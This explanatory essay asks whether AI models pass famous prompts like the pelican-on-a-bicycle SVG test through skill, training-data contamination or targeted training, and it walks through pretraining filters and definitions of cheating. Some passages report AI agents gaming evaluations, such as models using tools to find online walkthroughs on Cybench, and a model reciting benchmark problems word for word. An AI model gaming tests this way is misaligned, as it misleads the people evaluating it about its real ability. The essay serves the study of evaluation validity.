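# Do AI models pass famous test prompts through skill, cheating or online discussion in their training data?

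## Famous test prompts and why passing them is hard to interpret

The software developer Simon Willison tests new AI language models, the text-writing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is an image file made of code, so a language model can draw one by writing text. Willison published the test on his blog in October 2024, half as a joke. Two years later it is among the best-known informal tests in AI, and the strongest models draw the bird well. This may be because they have become good at drawing, because someone trained them for this prompt, or because they learned enough from the internet, which is now full of pelicans on bicycles. The same uncertainty applies to other viral prompts (widely known single questions that people put to each new model), such as the riddle about whether to walk or drive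 to a car wash.

### Drawing with numbers

In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) said he chose the subject because he likes pelicans and was "pretty sure" that there were no SVG files of pelicans on bicycles yet that a model could have trained on. He ran the prompt through 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The drawings were crude. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew the bicycle as two circles joined by a triangle, and the bird as a grey oval with a beak like a "yellow banana smile" and two legs dangling from the bottom.

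A photo file stores the colour of every dot. An SVG file lists shapes and where they go, and a web browser draws them. Willison logs the answers he gets on the code-sharing site GitHub, and one log from June 2026, under his account name simonw (2026), has the start of a drawing by Claude Sonnet 5: a canvas 400 units wide and 300 high, with a line for the ground at height 250. On a canvas like that, these four lines draw the ground, two wheels and one bar of the frame:

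```
<line x1="0" y1="250" x2="400" y2="250" stroke="brown"/>
<circle cx="130" cy="210" r="40" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
<circle cx="270" cy="210" r="40" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
<line x1="130" y1="210" x2="190" y2="210" stroke="black"/>
```

Heights count downward from the top edge. Each wheel has its centre at 210 and a radius of 40, so it touches the ground at 250. If the centre were at 200, the bicycle would float. The last line runs from the middle of the rear wheel to the point (190, 210), where the pedals turn. The rest of the drawing has to fit that point. The feet must end near it, the saddle must sit above it, and the body must sit on the saddle and still let a wing reach the handlebars. A model answering a single prompt usually can't look at the drawing and correct it, as a person would. In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*,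 Willison (2026) describes this problem with one of Google's own tools, which does not turn the code into a picture for the model, so he had to point out the visual mistakes himself.

The order of the lines matters too, because later shapes cover earlier ones. A cyclist has one leg on each side of the frame, so in a side view the code must draw the far leg, then the bicycle, then the near leg. In July 2025 Willison logged a model's written plan for the picture (simonw, 2025), and its second step was to draw the bicycle first "so that the pelican is on top". Following that plan exactly puts both legs on the near side, a natural mistake that models still make.

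A pelican riding a bicycle is also a hard subject to draw. In the conference talk *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison (2025) pointed out that most people cannot draw a bicycle from memory because they do not quite remember how the triangles of the frame fit together. Pelicans are hard to draw as well, and they are the wrong shape for cycling, so a model cannot succeed by roughly recalling a picture of a person on a bicycle and swapping the head.

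### What a model has read before the test

A benchmark is a fixed test that people run on many models to compare them. Most have hundreds or thousands of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. The pelican test has one prompt and no scoring rule, so viewers judge the picture for themselves.

How to interpret a benchmark result depends on what was in the model's training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how passages continue in a very large body of text, much of it from the web, which nobody reads in full beforehand. In post-training, the developer chooses the material, such as examples of good answers. This stage also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer rates each one, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a person, a program that checks whether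 code runs correctly, or a judge model, which is a language model that scores other models' outputs. According to Willison's *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 using automatically checked reinforcement learning to improve the code their models write. An SVG is code, so some of that training may have improved the pelican drawings even if nobody intended it to.

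Contamination is when the training data contains material that gives away a test, whether or not anyone intended it. In the textbook case, a maths benchmark's questions and answers are on a web page that ends up in the pretraining text, so a model can score well by recall. The pelican prompt has no answer key, but other models' drawings leak into the training data, along with people's remarks on what is wrong with them. For most of the prompt's history, those drawings were bad. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, warned that a model trained on his published collection would produce some very weird-looking birds.

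### How a joke became famous

Willison kept running the prompt on new models, posting each picture and usually adding a line about the state of the frame or the beak. By late November 2026 his blog had 163 posts under the pelican tag, most of them his notes on new releases. The habit spread to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Willison (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* that a pelican in the comments there is "kind of a tradition", and people ask him where it is when he is late. Dylan Castillo (2026) observed in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* that these comments are often among the most upvoted in threads about a new model.

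The companies had noticed by May 2025, when a pelican on a bicycle appeared briefly in the keynote of Google I/O, the company's yearly developer conference. Willison credited it to Alexander Chen, who had animated it in JavaScript with help from Google's model Gemini. The clip was a sign that people at Google knew the joke, but it was not a model's answer to the prompt. Willison closed his June talk with the clip, telling the audience "They're on to me" and saying he would have to switch to something else.

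He did not switch, and pelicans began appearing in more places. In February 2026 Google's Jeff Dean posted a video with an animated pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe in a tiny car. OpenAI's launch video for developers using GPT-6 Astra, in September, has a pelican just before the two-minute mark. A Dutch rock band put one in a music video in October. Willison also passed on a report from Claire Vo, who runs the AI service ChatPRD, that the pelican prompt was common among people who abuse its free trial, often to resell the AI access. He presumes they use it to identify the model they are using, since each family of models draws in a recognisable style.

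Failing the test can now embarrass a company. In early December 2026, people in China were mocking a clip from China Telecom's model Xingchen 4.1 in which the bicycle was embedded in the pelican's body. *中国电信自研AI生成鹈鹕骑车翻车！高管承认有短板* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site 快科技, reports that He Zhongjiang, the head of the company's AI subsidiary, publicly called it a bad case and said he had found it funny himself. He also said that better prompts would have given a better result, and that a version due the next month would make 3D animation much more stable. That promise was about animation in general, not pelicans, but it shows how one silly prompt can end up on a developer's list of things to fix.

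### What fame does to the test

A good drawing in October 2024 would have been fairly easy to interpret. If Willison was right that there was nothing to copy, the model must have put the picture together from what it had learned about birds, bicycles and coordinates. He was guessing, though, because outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models. Since then, two years of pelican drawings have appeared on the web, which models learn from, and developers now know about the test. A good drawing from a 2026 model could come from skill, practice on this one prompt or exposure to those earlier drawings, and the picture alone doesn't show which.

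For about a year the test still worked surprisingly well, and better models drew better pelicans. In July 2026 Willison judged this connection "mostly severed". GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, though he did not believe it was as good a model as Fable. A few months earlier, a version of Alibaba's Qwen small enough to run on his laptop had drawn a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7.

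The mismatch alone is not enough to show cheating or contamination, since one developer may care more about graphics than another. Willison doubted that anyone was training for his prompt, partly because he thought they would get caught.

Random variation would make the results hard to interpret even if the prompts weren't famous. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt gives a different drawing each time, and a single drawing makes it hard to tell a lucky run from a real improvement. Castillo collected three drawings for each of his prompts from each model and had a judge model rate them from 1 to 5. His estimates of how much any one developer favoured pelicans or bicycles still had error margins of about 0.6 points either way on average.

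People also disagree about what makes one drawing better than another. The blogger Sean Goedecke gives the example of one model that gets the feet onto the pedals and another that puts spokes in the wheels, and there is no good way to choose between them. For his 2025 talk, Willison had a small OpenAI model judge 500 head-to-head contests between about 30 pelicans, at a cost of 18 cents, and turned the results into a ranking of the kind used in chess. This gave him a consistent order for those particular drawings, but new drawings from the same models might have ranked differently.

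### How good the drawings are now

The improvement is recent. In November 2025, more than a year after the prompt became public, Willison still called the best models' attempts "laughably awful". Looking back at that month in a later talk, *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) showed a pelican by Claude Opus 4.5 that looked like a duck on a strangely shaped frame, and one by GPT-5.1 that was only slightly better. One exception was Willison's favourite at the time, by GPT-5, which had a bicycle with all the right pieces and a bird that was clearly pedalling it. But even after a year of public discussion that could have entered the training data, few models could get even the shape of the bicycle right.

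By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had drawn the best pelican Willison had seen from any Anthropic model. It used its highest effort setting, which controls how much working-out a model does before it answers. The drawing took almost 14 minutes and cost $3.30 (Willison, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*). The legs were on either side of the frame, the feet were on the pedals, and there was a fish in the basket. A Hacker News commenter called the benchmark solved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed three days later. Its cheapest drawing, at under 10 cents, was better than any that GPT-5.6 Sol had made at any setting, but below the top setting Astra still did not reliably put the legs on both sides of the frame (Willison, 2026, *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*).

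"Solved" is about right for the best runs of the best models, and too generous for the rest. These are some of the results that Willison posted in October and November 2026:

| Model (developer) | Effort setting | What he saw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | max | Good bicycle, good pelican, feet on the correct sides of the frame |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | Accurate frame, feet on the pedals on either side, fish in the basket |
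| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | xhigh | Good frame and legs; pouch slightly out of line with the beak |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | max | No picture at all: the model used up its allowance of 128,000 tokens (word pieces) on thinking |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | max | Good frame, feet on the pedals, but both legs on the same side |
| Mistral Large 4 preview (Mistral) | high | Great pouch; both pedals in front of the frame |
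| Muse Wonder (Meta) | max | Helmet and nice background; one bar missing from the bicycle |
| GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | max | Recognisable pelican on a bicycle that does not look as if it would steer |

Models often draw better pictures at higher effort settings. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen drew a plain, flat bird for 4 cents at one setting and a detailed beach scene for 24 cents at the next one up. The training data was the same for both pictures, so at least some of the quality seems to come from working out the picture while responding, though two single runs are weak evidence. With Meta's cheaper Muse Ember, however, Willison (2026) found that higher effort did not consistently produce a better-looking pelican, and one of the six runs failed to return a complete file.

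As their pelicans improved, the leading models also became much better at posters, presentations and other design work done through code. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) dates a sharp rise in their ability to build 3D models to roughly the four months before late November. We would expect good pelicans if models had learned to draw in general, but also if developers had trained them hard on drawing because tests like this one had made that skill visible. In either case, a little extra practice on the pelican itself would be hard to spot.

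When a model passes a test that thousands of people have discussed in public, it may have worked the problem out, its developer may have trained it for the test, or its training data may have included enough discussion of the test for it to pass. What evidence could distinguish these explanations?

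## What separates cheating, contamination and skill

Readers often tell Willison that his pelicans must be in the training data by now. He agreed in July 2026, writing that he was sure plenty of bad ones had ended up in the web crawls that companies use for pretraining. But he doubted that anyone at an AI company had set out to improve this one drawing separately from the model in general. His reason, given in a post that month, was that he would expect much better results if companies were training for his test.

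That reason is weaker now, because the best drawings of the autumn were very good. The distinction is still useful, though, because the training data could contain text about the pelicans, or developers could have trained the model for the prompt, without either having improved the drawing.

### Five explanations of a success

To explain a model's success, we have to name something without which it would have done worse. Success on a viral prompt has five main possible explanations.

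One explanation is general skill, which means the model would have passed even if nobody had published the prompt and its developer had given it no special training in that kind of task. The model composes the drawing itself, or infers that a car has to be at the car wash to get washed. Its training data may include a lot about bicycles, but it doesn't need to include anything about the test.

Contamination through commentary means that the training data included public discussion of the prompt, and that the model does better because of it. The discussion can include explanations, answers, or other models' attempts with people's verdicts on them. One sentence of commentary can contain the whole answer to a riddle, but for the pelican it is usually only a hint. The model can learn from a complaint that both legs are on the same side of the frame to avoid that mistake, but it still has to find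 coordinates for two legs. Copying a good SVG file that someone had posted would save it that work.

Targeted training means deliberately training or adjusting a model to do well on one known prompt. A developer could pay illustrators for a few hundred good drawings of pelicans on bicycles and train the model on them, or have the model draw the scene thousands of times and reward the best attempts.

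In task-family training, the developer trains the model on a whole kind of task, such as drawing in SVG. Willison thought Google might have trained Gemini this way to draw any animal on any vehicle. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call the general practice "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They say it is not malpractice, unlike training on the test data, but that it confounds comparisons between models.

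The last candidate is a fix outside the weights, the numbers that training sets inside a model. A company can add a line about car washes to the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot gets before the user's message, or let the model search the web for the answer. Users often can't see such additions. When Willison sent the pelican prompt to Kimi K3, the service counted 95 tokens, though OpenAI's software counts 10 for the same words. It counted 86 for the single word "hi". So a hidden text of about 85 tokens probably precedes every message, and the model refused to reveal it. Since the same text seems to come before "hi", it is unlikely to be a special response to pelicans. It could still contain a line about them, but there is no sign that it does.

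Web search has already spoiled some results on ordinary benchmarks. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the logs of tests run by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they found models using their coding tools to look up walkthroughs and answers online. At least 0.3% of the logs contained a success achieved this way. That is rare, but a famous riddle would be much easier to look up than a hacking exercise.

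### More than one can be true

Several explanations can be true of the same result. Suppose a model's general skill would earn its pelican drawing 3 points out of 5, and practice on all sorts of SVG drawings raises that to 4. The model has also read many complaints about legs on the wrong side of the bicycle frame, so it gets the legs right and scores 4.5. Here we can ask how much each cause added, but that question has no clear answer when either of two causes would have been enough alone. For example, a model may be able to work out the car wash riddle and also have read the answer a hundred times. It would still pass if it hadn't read the discussion, and it might also pass with a weaker grasp of errands and cars.

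Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, write the part of a score that depends on contamination as a difference:

Δ = s_B − s_0

Here s_B is the model's expected score on the benchmark, and s_0 is its expected score on ideal questions from which contamination has been excluded as far as possible. Nobody can measure s_0 for the pelican directly, so testers use similar prompts, such as a flamingo on a scooter, and hope they are equally hard. If the flamingo is easier to draw, the comparison can hide a real advantage for the pelican. Even a clear gap would not show whether the advantage came from commentary or targeted training, because both can produce one. General training on SVG drawing would improve the flamingo too and leave no gap.

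The hardest line to draw is between task-family training and general skill, because models get skills through practice. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tried to measure how much of an apparent gain in ability was only familiarity with a kind of test. They compared a maths model from Alibaba with versions of it trained further in mathematical reasoning, which led by 27% on average. They then briefly trained all the models, including the original, for the tests. The models first did reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, then practised on the test questions without the answers, rewarded for giving their own most common answer. The lead almost vanished, so the original seems to have already had most of the ability but lacked practice.

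The method compares final answers, so it does not carry over directly to drawings. But it suggests that practice on a kind of task can bring out an existing ability as well as create a new one. A model that has practised SVG drawing until it can draw any animal on any vehicle has a real skill, but that skill isn't evidence that the model is good at other things. For the first year or so, people watched the pelican test mainly because it seemed to predict how good models were at other things.

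### What counts as cheating

A developer cheats only if it knows about the test, intends to raise the result on it, and presents that result as something it is not, usually as a sign of general ability. An inflated result alone is therefore not enough to show cheating.

It is now easy to show that the biggest companies, at least, know about the pelican test. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*, noticed a Google demonstration of Gemini 4 Carbon in which the model had built a 3D game where the player explores the company's campus as a pelican on one of its bicycles. But knowing about the test doesn't mean that a company trained a model for it.

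Training a model for the pelican prompt is harmless in itself, so it matters how the developer presents the result. A company that disclosed the training would deceive nobody. If it trained for the prompt in secret and then put the drawing in a launch video, knowing that viewers would take it as a sign of how good the model was, it seems fair to call that cheating. Most of the drawings that people argue about, however, come from Willison and other users and are not scores published by a developer. If a company kept quiet about the training and let other people post the drawings, the charge would be weaker, though the company would still benefit from viewers' mistake.

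Researchers who test AI agents use "cheating" differently. Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, write that "cheated" in this sense "names an outcome, not a motive". That usage is sensible for someone who only needs to know whether a score is valid, but in an argument about companies, most people will hear an accusation of fraud. It is clearer to keep "cheating" for what developers do and "contamination" for what is in the data.

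Contamination can inflate a score substantially without anyone having cheated. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment with ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers gave it a few solved examples and a question from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and let it keep writing after its answer. It wrote out the next problems in the test, in order and word for word, including a misspelling of "example". In all, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval's problems along with their reference solutions. When the researchers marked every recited item wrong across 20 benchmarks, the model's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among the four models they compared. The model might have solved some of those items anyway, so the detected leaks added at most 16.6 points to its average.

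The copied misspelling is very strong evidence that the test was in the training data, but it doesn't show how the test got there. Someone may have added it on purpose, or it may have come in with a batch of public code. The score is equally misleading in either case. The same method would reveal little about the pelican, which has no fixed answer to recite. Because the method counts only exact copies, it would also miss a model that had learned from people's remarks and reworded them.

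### When a company knows and does nothing

Negligence falls between an accident and cheating. The company knows that people discuss the test online and could remove the discussion from its training data, but doesn't bother.

Some developers check their training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find shared passages, near-copies, and tasks with the same meaning in different words. Adding the pelican prompt to a list like that would be easy, but cleaning a whole web crawl is much harder. Song and colleagues point out that removing exact copies can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and other models' outputs. Thorough cleaning also has a drawback, since a model that had never read about the pelican test could not tell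 a user what it is.

It would be harsh to call a company negligent just for failing to protect a blogger's joke test from contamination, but the charge becomes reasonable once the company uses the result to promote a model. Angulo and colleagues have designed a disclosure form for test scores. They allow "unknown" as an entry for contamination but ask for the reason: nobody could know, nobody checked, or the company knows and is keeping it confidential. Outsiders can honestly say they could not know what is in a commercial model's training data. A developer that holds the data would often have to give one of the other two reasons, though even a careful search can miss discussion that never quotes the prompt.

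Negligence makes a company's claims less trustworthy. It still falls short of cheating, because the company did not set out to raise the result.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a data vendor sells a collection of drawings called "animals on vehicles" and never mentions Willison's test. For the company that buys it, this is task-family training, even if the vendor had the pelican in mind. The collection's contents matter more than its name. If it covers forty animals evenly, the model gets practice in a kind of drawing. If a third of the pictures are pelicans on bicycles, the vendor is selling training for the test, and a buyer who looked through the files would notice. A buyer might also choose the even collection purely to get a better pelican. That motive would be suspect, but the model would also learn to draw the other thirty-nine animals, so a good pelican would be much less misleading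 about its skill.

In the second case, a company trains on its users' chats, and some of them contain the pelican prompt. This is quite likely, given how common the prompt was among people abusing ChatPRD's free trial. *Position* (2023), a critique of claims about language models, had already noted that thousands of researchers sent OpenAI their trickiest test questions before the company stopped using such data by default in spring 2023. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that people testing closed models through web interfaces had exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets.

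A chat may contain the prompt, the model's attempt and the user's complaint about it, so training on it can have the same effect as training on public commentary. This is contamination without targeting if the company uses the chats without singling out this prompt, but it becomes targeted training if an engineer notices the pelicans and gives them extra weight. Private prompts are also vulnerable, because a tester who never publishes a question can still give it to the company by typing it into a chatbot.

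In the third case, the training data contains no pelicans, but an engineer asks several versions of a new model for the famous drawing and keeps the version with the best result. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of agents that take shortcuts, describes the general problem. When someone repeatedly uses the same test, information about it can reach the model through the evaluator rather than through the data.

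How much it helps to pick the version with the best pelican drawing depends on luck. Suppose the engineer scores one drawing from each of ten versions on a five-point scale. True pelican ability varies between versions with a standard deviation of 0.3, and chance shifts each drawing's score with a standard deviation of 0.6. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.6²), or about 0.67. The best of ten values from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning drawing looks about 1 point better than average. But true ability accounts for only a fifth of the variance (0.09 out of 0.45), so later users can expect an improvement of only about 0.2 points. Some of that improvement may reflect a better model overall. The engineer would gain more by comparing many drawings from each version.

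If the engineer chooses the version because of its pelican, this counts as targeted training, a deliberate adjustment for one prompt, but it hardly does if the drawing is a quick check alongside hundreds of other measurements. OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin denied this sort of training in a remark that Willison quoted in November 2025: "we do not hill climb on svg art". To hill climb is to keep trying changes and keep those that raise a score. The denial covers all SVG drawing, including the pelican. It does not rule out accidental exposure, and it is a year old, so it can't show how OpenAI made its GPT-6 models.

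Finally, a model may learn from another model's outputs. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) relays a warning that contamination is getting harder to avoid because developers often use larger models to write training data for smaller ones. The smaller model's training data is contaminated if those outputs include pelicans on bicycles, even if its developer never saw them. Training on SVG drawings of other subjects counts as task-family training instead. The smaller model can also gain real ability this way. In Wang and Heckel's experiment, a model that had learned from a stronger one's answers kept a lead even after every model had practised.

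The pelicans drawn by the Chinese GLM models are a possible example. Those from GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 had a distinctive style, while Willison finds those from GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 much closer to what he gets from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Learning from those models' outputs could explain the change, but similar training methods or the same pictures on the web could too. Copying the style also wouldn't mean copying the skill, since the bicycle GLM-5.4 drew did not look as if it would steer.

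### Where commentary fits among the types of contamination

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types according to which precautions fail to stop it. Direct contamination is exposure to the test item itself in any form. Derivative contamination is exposure to the material used to write the item. Temporal contamination affects questions about the future or about discoveries when the training data already includes the outcome. Distributional contamination means the item is new but its pattern is so familiar that the model can skip the intended reasoning. Acquired contamination occurs when the model gets the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

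Commentary on a test item counts as direct contamination, even if it never quotes the prompt. Contamination is direct when keeping the test item secret would have prevented the exposure. Nobody would have written a complaint about the pelican's legs, for example, if Willison had never shared his prompt. In derivative contamination, the test item is drawn from source material that is also in the training data. For the pelican, the nearest equivalent would be ordinary pages about bicycle frames and pelican anatomy.

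Nobody objects to a model having read those pages, and a condition from Angulo and colleagues explains why. Earlier exposure is contamination only if it lets the model reach the score by some means other than the ability the test is supposed to show. If the pelican test is supposed to show that a model can draw a scene it has never seen drawn, training on other models' pelicans spoils it, but training on bicycle diagrams does not. If it is only supposed to show that the model can draw a pelican on a bicycle, neither spoils it. Much of the disagreement over the test comes from people expecting it to show different things.

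Task-family training is closest to distributional contamination, but a model that can draw any animal on any vehicle has not skipped anything. A web search during the test is clearly acquired contamination. A helpful line in the system prompt is harder to classify. The general rule counts it as acquired because it arrives during the test, but Angulo and colleagues describe acquiring as something the model does, and here the company supplies the answer.

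These types of contamination don't account for intent, which is their main drawback for questions about cheating. A company that trained on hundreds of specially made pelican drawings and one that accidentally included a discussion thread in its training data would both have direct contamination. The types are more useful for choosing a remedy. Angulo and colleagues stress that a private test set protects only against the direct type. If a prompt for an otter on a tractor stayed secret, it would rule out commentary and targeted training, but not general practice in drawing animals on vehicles.

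The scheme is also new. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders use it to judge what 29 documents disclosed about their tests. The coders' agreement on individual items ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of those figures are low only because most documents did not mention the subject, which left the coders little to agree about. But after seeing the disagreements, the researchers wrote the rule that classes commentary as direct contamination, and they have not yet tested it.

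### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in how far improvement should spread beyond the famous prompt. Castillo tested this with a grid of eight animals and six vehicles. If a company had trained for the famous prompt, he expected its models to do unusually well on pelicans, on bicycles, or on the two together. If it had trained on SVG drawing in general, its models would do better across the whole grid, and their results would look the same as those of models that were simply good. Telling general SVG training from overall skill requires a task unrelated to drawing.

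The table shows what to expect if each explanation acted alone, after allowing for difficulty and for luck in single attempts.

| Explanation | Famous prompt | Similar prompts | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skill | Good | About as good | Usually good too |
| Contamination through commentary | Better than the model's skill would suggest, especially if the answer can be copied | Worse, except where the same hint applies, such as how a bicycle frame fits together | No change |
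| Targeted training | Better than the model's skill would suggest, possibly by a lot | Worse, with some benefit to other pelicans and other bicycles | No change |
| Task-family training | Good | About as good, if they belong to the same kind of task | Little or no change |
| Line in the system prompt | Good only while the line is there | Depends on how broadly the company worded the line | No change |
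| Live web search | Good only with search on, if the answer is online | Worse, unless their answers are online too | Better wherever a search finds the answer |

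## How online discussion of a prompt gets into a model

Online discussion can help a model pass a test only if the text survives several rounds of filtering and the model learns something usable from it. Most developers say little about their filters, but two reports describe them in detail: *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit that publishes its training data, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection. We can use them to follow an imaginary blog post in which the blogger shows a new model's drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle and complains that both legs are on the same side of the bicycle.

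### From a post to the weights

Once the post is public, a crawler can copy it. A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Much training text comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that crawls a large part of the web and gives the results away. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Reflection started with 245 billion pages, some from other suppliers.

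The developer then reduces each page to its text. This keeps the complaint about the legs but drops the picture, and it keeps the code behind the picture only if the blogger printed it on the page. Willison's 2025 post about training for pelicans includes a written description of GPT-5's drawing that praises its "spokes on wheels, correct shape frame, nice pedals". A model can learn from that description what a good bicycle has, but not the coordinates for drawing one.

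Next the developer throws out pages that look like junk. The Olmo 3 team removed spam, very short and very long pages, pages with too many symbols or too few letters, and pages that weren't in English. These and similar rules cut the collection by about 85%. An English complaint about a drawing would usually pass, but a page full of SVG code might not, because it is mostly symbols and numbers. A filter like this therefore probably lets in more discussion of pelican drawings than code for them. Reflection handles technical pages separately, because standard filters would have removed at least 80% of the technical web text it wanted to keep. Its newer method may let more drawing code through.

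The next step removes duplicates. In the Olmo 3 collection, two-thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others. The team also removed near-copies, and passages of 500 bytes or more that kept recurring. If twenty sites copy the imaginary post, the model is trained on it about once. But if a hundred people each write their own complaint about a different pelican, this step keeps all of them.

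Both developers also score pages for quality, using a small model trained on examples of good text. For Olmo 3, the good examples included answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and a million logged conversations with ChatGPT. A thread explaining why you have to drive to the car wash looks a lot like those examples, so it would probably score well. The best pages can get extra copies, up to seven for Olmo 3 and about two for Beam.

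The model is then pretrained on the remaining text, and each passage adjusts its weights slightly. The complaint about the legs affects the model at this stage, usually by a tiny amount. Post-training comes next, followed by release.

The process takes time, so a new model's training data lacks the latest posts. Olmo 3's main web collection ends on 31 December 2024, about two months after Willison published his prompt. The model came out in late 2025, so this collection misses almost a year of pelicans posted before the release. A single cutoff date can mislead, though, because different sources end at different times. Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, while a smaller crawl of selected websites, used in a later stage of training, ran until June 2025. Post-training examples can be newer still.

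### Why filters for test questions miss the pelican

Developers also try to remove known test questions from training data, usually by searching for matching text. Reflection splits each question into overlapping windows of 13 tokens and removes any training document that contains at least 30% of them. The pelican prompt has 10 tokens by OpenAI's count, too few to fill one window. Even if Reflection had put the prompt on its list, the filter would have had nothing to match, unless Reflection's software splits the prompt into at least 13 tokens.

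Other string searches have the same problem. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) checks benchmarks against huge text collections by comparing strings of 50 characters, but the pelican prompt has only 45. Shorter strings would help a little. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared windows of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens, and found that almost any length above 8 missed questions whose exposure had raised scores. The pelican prompt contains three 8-token windows, but searching for them would still find only pages that quote the prompt, and people often complain about a pelican's legs without quoting it.

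A more basic problem is that a filter can only look for prompts on a list. The Olmo 3 team searched for the benchmarks it used in its own evaluations, and Willison's prompt isn't in any of them. The team also searched only the data for the later stages of training, so the main web collection went into training unchecked.

A riddle of several sentences would give an exact-match filter plenty of text to compare, but people retell riddles in their own words. Searching by meaning can catch these retellings. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searches a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data for semantic duplicates, which are texts that state or solve the same problem in different words. Reflection also searched its competitive programming examples by meaning, but again to protect formal coding benchmarks.

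### Code, chats and older models

Besides web pages, developers train models on public code, which can include SVG files. GitHub files made up about 7% of Olmo 3's pretraining text. When Reflection found identical files in several GitHub projects, it preferred the copy from the project with more stars and forks, so a popular gallery of pelican drawings would keep its files. But Reflection also cut back on file types that were too common, including markup, which includes SVG, so drawings may be scarcer in its training data than on GitHub.

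Test prompts can also get into a model through user chats. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) treats contamination after a model's release as a separate category from contamination during pretraining and fine-tuning. The estimate of 4.7 million exposed test samples comes from *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), which covered the early period of ChatGPT. Companies' data policies have changed since then, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

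Chat logs can be more useful for training a model than blog posts, because a user who complains about a pelican drawing often gets a new version. If the new version is better, the log contains the complaint followed by the corrected coordinates. On the web, the code is often in a GitHub log and the criticism on a blog.

Older models also produce training text. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit posts and their comments into about 100 million multiple-choice questions for Olmo 3. These questions supplied 6% of the text for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The team used only forums with academic content, so threads about pelicans are unlikely to be included. But the same method would turn a thread about a riddle into a quiz question with the right answer marked. It would also change the wording, making the thread harder to find by string matching.

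The Olmo 3 team also used reasoning written by several other models, including Google's Gemini, as training data. If one of those models had learned a riddle's answer from online discussion, its reasoning could pass the answer on to a model that was not trained on the discussion.

### What commentary can teach

Commentary can contain five useful things: the answer, the reason for it, sample outputs, judgments of those outputs, and the fact that the prompt is a test. How much each one helps differs greatly between the two main prompts.

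The answer to the car wash riddle is one word, "drive", and a model that has learned to connect that word with the question can pass without understanding anything. Learning the reason, that the car has to be there, is more useful. The reason still applies when someone rewords the question, and it may help with other errands where the item being serviced has to be there. A model that learned the reason from a forum has arguably learned something real, even though passing the test no longer shows that it could have worked the reason out alone.

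The only answer a model could copy for the pelican prompt is a complete drawing. A sample SVG gives the model shapes and coordinates, good or bad. People's comments on drawings are mostly short and about the bicycle frame, the beak or the legs. Some are easy to turn into code. For example, one sentence can explain how to order the shapes so that the legs appear on both sides of the frame. "The frame is the wrong shape" is much less helpful because it leaves out where the bars should go.

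Recognising that a prompt is a test could also help a model. A model that recognises the car wash question as a famous trick might look for the trick, even if it can't recall the answer. One that recognises the pelican prompt might take more care over the details people are known to check. This depends on the model using what it has read about a test while taking it, and researchers have studied whether models can do this.

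### Learning behaviour from descriptions

In the best-known experiment, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (*Taken out of context*, 2023) invented seven chatbots and trained models on descriptions of them. They described one chatbot, Pangolin, as answering in German, but included no examples of its answers in the training data. At test time, they asked the model to reply as Pangolin to an ordinary question in English, without mentioning German.

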